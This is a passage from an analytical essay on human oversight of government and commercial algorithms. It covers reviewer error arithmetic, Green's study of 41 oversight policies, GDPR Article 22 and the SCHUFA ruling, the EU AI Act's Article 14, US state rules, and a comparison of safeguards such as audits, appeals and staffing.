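Reviewers can also change decisions that were right. Let *e* be the share of decisions that a program gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and *o* the share of right decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

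*c* × *e* > *o* × (1 − *e*).

Human reviewers have a harder time improving on a program's decisions as the program gets more accurate. Suppose a program gets 5% of 10,000 cases wrong and a reviewer corrects 60% of those errors, or 300. The review helps only if she wrongly overturns fewer than 300 of the 9,500 correct decisions, or about 3.2%. If the program's error rate falls to 1%, the same reviewer corrects 60 errors and has to wrongly overturn fewer than 60 of the 9,900 correct decisions, or about 0.6%.

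*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites evidence that judges in several parts of the United States often overrode software recommendations to release defendants before trial, and so detained more people. They were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. The judges may have detained more people because they cared more about public safety than the software's designers did, but that doesn't explain why they treated Black and white defendants with equal scores differently.

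The formula counts all mistakes equally, but an agency does not have to. It could let reviewers overturn a program's refusals but not its approvals. Wrongly overturning a decision would then cost public money but would never deny an eligible tenant help with rent.

Better design can make reviewers more useful. Green points to experiments in which people did better when they made a preliminary decision before seeing the software's suggestion. However, this takes about as long as deciding without software, so it gives up much of the saving. The system can also withhold its suggestion when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. Withholding suggestions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led clinicians to miss more diagnoses, perhaps because they took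 the lack of a suggestion as a sign that nothing was wrong.

People sometimes do just as well without AI. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of checking whether published social science can be reproduced. People with an AI assistant did better than teams led by AI, but no better than people working without it.

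### Green's study of 41 policies

Governments have often required human oversight without checking whether it works. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasised that officials kept their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

A rule against solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy, because an agency can add a person who signs whatever the software recommends. Preserving discretion doesn't help if people use it badly, as the judges seem to have done. Under policies that require meaningful input, reviewers should generally understand the system, consider all the relevant information and have the authority to disagree. But Green cites studies in which explanations of an algorithm's advice made people trust it more even when it was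 wrong, and others in which automation bias persisted after training.

He also argues that these policies do harm by making a bad system seem safe. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators were careless, but they also served as a moral crumple zone for the people who had chosen and supplied the system.

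Green finds a contradiction in a 2016 decision by Wisconsin's Supreme Court. The court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing, partly because the judge in that case would have imposed the same sentence without it. But there is no reason to use scores that never change a sentence, and if they do change sentences, the judge's involvement doesn't show whether the scores are good enough.

His evidence is strongest for risk scores and facial recognition, but it is mixed. An evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The evidence therefore doesn't justify concluding that people can't supervise software, but an agency should have to show that its own reviewers can.

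### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, but it allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

A chain of systems makes it hard to say which step is the decision. In the case about SCHUFA, the German credit agency, a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and said its customers made the decisions.

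In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that when SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produces a credit score, this is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, the applicant could not have gotten an explanation, because SCHUFA could have said that it hadn't decided anything, and the lender wouldn't have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The judgment allows a court to look beyond the final signature to the automated steps before it. In the invented housing case, the clerk who signed Marta's letter had one minute and relied entirely on two automated checks, so a court might treat one of those checks as the decision. But the court gave no figure for how closely someone must follow a score. The judgment is also harder to apply when five systems each contribute a little and nobody relies strongly on any one of them.

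The EU is considering changes to Article 22. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also have made clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would have given banks and insurers more freedom to automate.

The Council of the EU, where member governments negotiate, has resisted part of this. In March, the digital rights group EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the first compromise text appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) reports that a May draft kept much of the rewrite but restored the existing "right not to be subject" to such decisions. That draft also moved the point about contracts to the non-binding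 explanatory introduction and asked the EU's data protection board to write guidelines. Barczentewicz, who favours the Commission's reforms, objects that this gives regulators too much power to interpret the law.

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The current Article 22 applies until the two sides adopt a new text.

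### The AI Act's oversight duty

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's AI Act also covers systems that only assist a person. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, override their results and stop them. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

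Article 14 also names automation bias and calls for overseers to stay aware of it. The evidence Green cites suggests that awareness alone won't be enough. The Act sets no minimum review time per case, so a trained reviewer with full authority could still have only 2.9 seconds.

The Act may also exempt a system in one of these fields from high-risk status if it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for someone else's assessment, unless it profiles people. A program that sorts incoming documents could qualify. It makes no decisions, but if it files a medical certificate under the wrong heading, every later stage may treat the certificate as missing.

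These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards, guidance and national authorities. Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the AI changes were adopted on 29 June 2026.

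### American state rules

California's September 2026 ban on firing workers by AI alone protects people from the most extreme version of the warehouse chain described earlier, in which no supervisor sees a case before the software punishes someone. Like "solely" in Article 22, the word "alone" leaves open how much a person has to do, so the ban may not cover a manager who approves 12 dismissals in a minute without judging any of them.

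California's privacy regulator has written a more demanding definition of human involvement in separate rules on automated decisions by businesses, which must comply from January 2027. The person involved must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. This would exclude a manager who approves dismissals without reading them, provided that someone checks how managers actually work.

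Several states also have rules for their own agencies. Washington's 2020 law on facial recognition requires that high-impact decisions get "meaningful human review" from a trained person with the authority to change them. A 2023 Connecticut law requires state agencies to assess an AI system for unlawful discrimination before they use it, and to publish an inventory of their systems. Connecticut's approach can stop a bad system before it harms anyone, while Washington's depends on a reviewer noticing each mistake.

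### Comparing the safeguards

Human review of each case is one of several possible safeguards. These safeguards correct different failures, so an agency that needs to protect people from more than one kind of harm can't choose one on cost alone.

| Safeguard | Failure it can repair | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public justification and approval | A few people set a harmful rule unseen | Months or years of delay | Legislators may approve a bad rule |
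| Official with power to stop the system | Managers keep using a system they know is faulty | A backlog while it is off | The official may want to keep it running |
| Appeal to a person with authority | One person's case is wrong | Staff time and waiting | Few people appeal |
| Outside audit | The same fault affects many cases | Fees and access to records | The auditor may come late or depend on the client |
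| Varied models and data | Checks repeat each other's mistakes | A second system and more cases for staff | Models often share errors |
| Minimum staffing | Nobody is left who can object or take over | Wages | Staff may still approve everything |

#### Public justification and approval

Green would ban some uses and make agencies justify any other system before they use it. For other uses, an agency would have to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how reliable the software is. Reliable software could handle decisions that need little discretion, such as paying child benefit after a registered birth. People would make most other decisions, with help from software only if experiments showed that it improved their judgement. The agency would run these experiments on ordinary people, then on its own staff, and keep monitoring after launch.

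The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has used a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018, with a public meeting and a city council vote.

Past failures such as the Arkansas care cuts partly support this, and Australian ministers would have found it harder to launch Robodebt if they had been required to publish their lawyers' advice. But the Dutch parliament openly passed the childcare benefit law without a hardship clause. Green asks for experimental evidence that human oversight works, but there is no comparable evidence that public approval leads to better systems.

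The delay could be long. The United States took three years to revise its limits on fine-particle pollution through a public comment process like one that Green recommends. A council vote would be faster, but any delay harms people if the new system would have been better than the old one.

#### An official who can stop the system

Robodebt lasted for years partly because the people who could stop it had a financial reason not to. A named official who could switch off a system but was not responsible for its savings would have less reason to ignore warnings.

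Giving an official the authority to intervene isn't enough when a system fails as quickly as Knight Capital's did. In the flash crash, prices began to recover only after an automatic pause in trading. Automatic limits are therefore better suited to trading, while a human official is better suited to overseeing systems that do harm over weeks.

The official also needs another way to decide cases if she stops the system. Suppose an agency handles 10,000 cases a month and has kept ten staff who can each decide 300 a month. If the official stops the software, 7,000 people will still be waiting at the end of the first month. She may well leave a faulty program running to avoid that. One solution is to stop only the software's refusals and cancellations and let payments continue, though the agency will then make some overpayments.

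#### Appeals

An appeal can correct a wrong decision in one person's case, and reversals can reveal a wider problem. KFF found that in 2023, patients in Medicare plans run by private insurers appealed 11.7% of refusals to approve care in advance. The insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals they reconsidered, or about 96 of every 1,000 refusals overall.

The other 883 patients didn't appeal. Their cases were probably weaker on average, but if insurers would have reversed even a fifth of these denials, about 177 patients missed an approval they would have won. Green points out that a right to human intervention relies on people to act after a decision has harmed them, and that many lack the knowledge or means to do so.

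Appeals cost an agency little partly because few people file them. If an appeal takes two hours at €40 an hour, 500 appeals cost €40,000, and 5,000 cost €400,000. An agency that makes appeals easier should therefore expect to spend more. It can reduce the harm of waiting by continuing payments until the appeal is decided, but it may not recover the money from people who lose.

#### Outside audits

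Auditors can find faults that no single applicant would notice, without examining many cases. If a fault affects one case in 200, a random sample of 960 cases has a 99% chance of including at least one example. If the auditor recognises the fault only 31% of the time, the rate for rule-based errors in Beck and colleagues' experiment, the chance of spotting at least one example falls to 77%. That is still far better than the same ten reviewers would do by glancing at all 100,000 cases.

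An audit that comes late doesn't help the people already harmed. The Dutch data protection authority ruled against the childcare benefit risk model in 2020, seven years after the tax administration began using it.

Many organisations may never publish an audit. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring software. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their software.

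An audit's reliability depends partly on who pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For some plants, the experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. Auditing software differs from measuring pollution, but a company paid by the agency it audits has the same reason to be lenient.

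#### Varied models and data

A second model can help select cases for human review. Suppose two models each get 5% of 100,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and a person reviews the cases on which they disagree. If the models' errors were independent, staff would review 9,500 cases and miss only the 250 that both models got wrong. With an error correlation of 0.39, the average Kohli found among nine language models, staff would review about 5,800 cases and miss about 2,100 that both got wrong.

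Even with correlated errors, the second model cuts the number of mistakes that nobody has a chance to catch from 5,000 to 2,100. This is a good result for a second opinion, though much worse than a buyer who assumed the errors were independent would expect. The 5,800 reviews would take about 1,930 hours at 20 minutes each.

It also depends on the models having different information, but both of Marta's checks used the same information. A phone call to her or her employer would have helped more than another model.

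#### Minimum staffing

A legal minimum number of deciders would keep people in place who can refuse an improper order, notice a strange pattern or take over when the software stops. The evidence for staffing rules comes mostly from other kinds of work. In 2016, the Australian state of Queensland limited the number of patients per nurse in 27 hospitals. In *The Lancet* (2021), McHugh and colleagues compared these hospitals with 28 others. They found that better staffing reduced deaths and readmissions, and estimated that the savings were about twice the cost of the extra nurses. Nurses do far more than check a computer's decisions, so a benefits agency couldn't expect the same return.

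Keeping 100 decision-makers whom the software had made unnecessary would cost about €5 million a year, based on the €50,000 per worker that the Kela director general's estimate implies.

Those decision-makers would also need practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. After its introduction, doctors working without the AI found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so other changes may have contributed. If the AI did cause the decline, an agency that wants its staff to be able to take over should have them decide some cases from start to finish without AI.

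New York passed a law in 2024 that protects state employees from losing their jobs or hours because of AI. This may keep people employed, but it doesn't guarantee that they will still make decisions. For example, an agency could keep all seventy of its decision-makers but only have them sign letters.
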